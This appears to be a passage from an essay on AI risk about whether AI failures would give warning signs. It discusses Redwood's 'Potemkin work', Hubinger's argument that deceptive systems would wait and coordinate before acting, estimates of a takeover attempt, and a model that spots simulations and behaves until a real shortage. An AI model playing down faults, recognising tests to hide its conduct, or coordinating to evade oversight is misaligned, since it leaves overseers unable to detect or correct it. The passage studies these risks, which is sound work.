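Even when people notice a fault, they may not think it serious enough to give up a useful product. Redwood thinks this could happen with fitness-seekers, partly because people get used to misbehaviour that worsens gradually. Similarly, in 2023 Christiano did not expect people to stop using language models if one threatened to kill a user's family over a bad rating. Jackson warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which would make it harder to recognise the ones that point to something worse.

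Waymo's history is mixed evidence on whether people would stop a shared failure in time. The company put its cars back on freeways after a repair that fell short, but California then barred them even though Waymo had reported no injuries. The regulator may have acted on such fairly mild evidence because stopping the cars caused little disruption. The same evidence might not be enough to stop a model that hospitals needed every day.

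The repair may be poor. Redwood's main near-term worry is that fitness-seekers will do "Potemkin work", which looks good where people can check it and is careless elsewhere. This would be especially harmful in AI safety research, where results are hard to check. If a developer used such a model to look for faults in the purchasing model, it might produce a convincing report and miss the hoarding. The model need not plan to mislead anyone, but Redwood notes that today's models also play down problems in their work, so some of these cases would involve deception.

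### The dispute over warning signs

In 2020, Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would be very similar, and he expected a disaster caused by deceptive systems to come without warning. If one deployed system were deceptive, the others probably would be too, with similar goals. They could wait until they were strong enough and then act together, so by the time their misconduct became visible, it would be too late to recover. Different systems might act sooner, because any that waited would risk another system acting first or replacing it.

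The critic who had questioned Hubinger's views on fine-tuning replied that warnings could come in many ways. A system might be too incompetent to deceive well, try and get caught, or take a poor chance because it was about to be replaced. People or another AI system might also expose a deceptive system. The critic thought that similarity between systems made only exposure by another AI system less likely. Hubinger answered that it also made a system less likely to get caught or take a poor chance, since a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle and a system has little to fear from a replacement with the same goals.

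Hubinger and the critic disagreed partly over what counts as a warning. Hubinger meant obvious real-world harm from a deployed model, while the critic also counted laboratory findings that could persuade experts. The critic later estimated how likely different levels of harm were, assuming that AI progress was gradual and that nobody had solved the problem by the time systems could deliberately cause the harm. The estimates were 95% for an incident that mainly damaged trust, 90% for something comparable to a crime, 60% for major damage and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

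A third participant defended Hubinger's reasoning with the example of a mutiny. A crew's anger may grow gradually, but the captain sees no small mutinies first, because the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. Similarly, gradual progress in AI would not guarantee small failures first if systems learned to judge their chances of winning before they could win.

This argument is much weaker for a failure without deception, because Hubinger's reason for expecting silence no longer applies. The purchasing copies hoard as soon as deliveries slow, without judging their chances, even if only one town is affected and the hoarding is certain to be noticed. Their similarity helps here, because one copy's behaviour in a small shortage shows what the others would do in the same position. Wheaton notes in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that many scenarios of existential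 catastrophe depend heavily on models that deceive their developers.

Developers may still get no warning of a non-deceptive fault, but only because the situation that triggers it has not yet occurred or because nobody has put the evidence together. They can do something about both. If a purchasing copy has a non-deceptive fault that makes it hoard during a shortage, it should also hoard in a sufficiently realistic simulation of one, provided that somebody thinks to run it. A deceptive model might recognise the simulation as a test and order sensibly until a real shortage.
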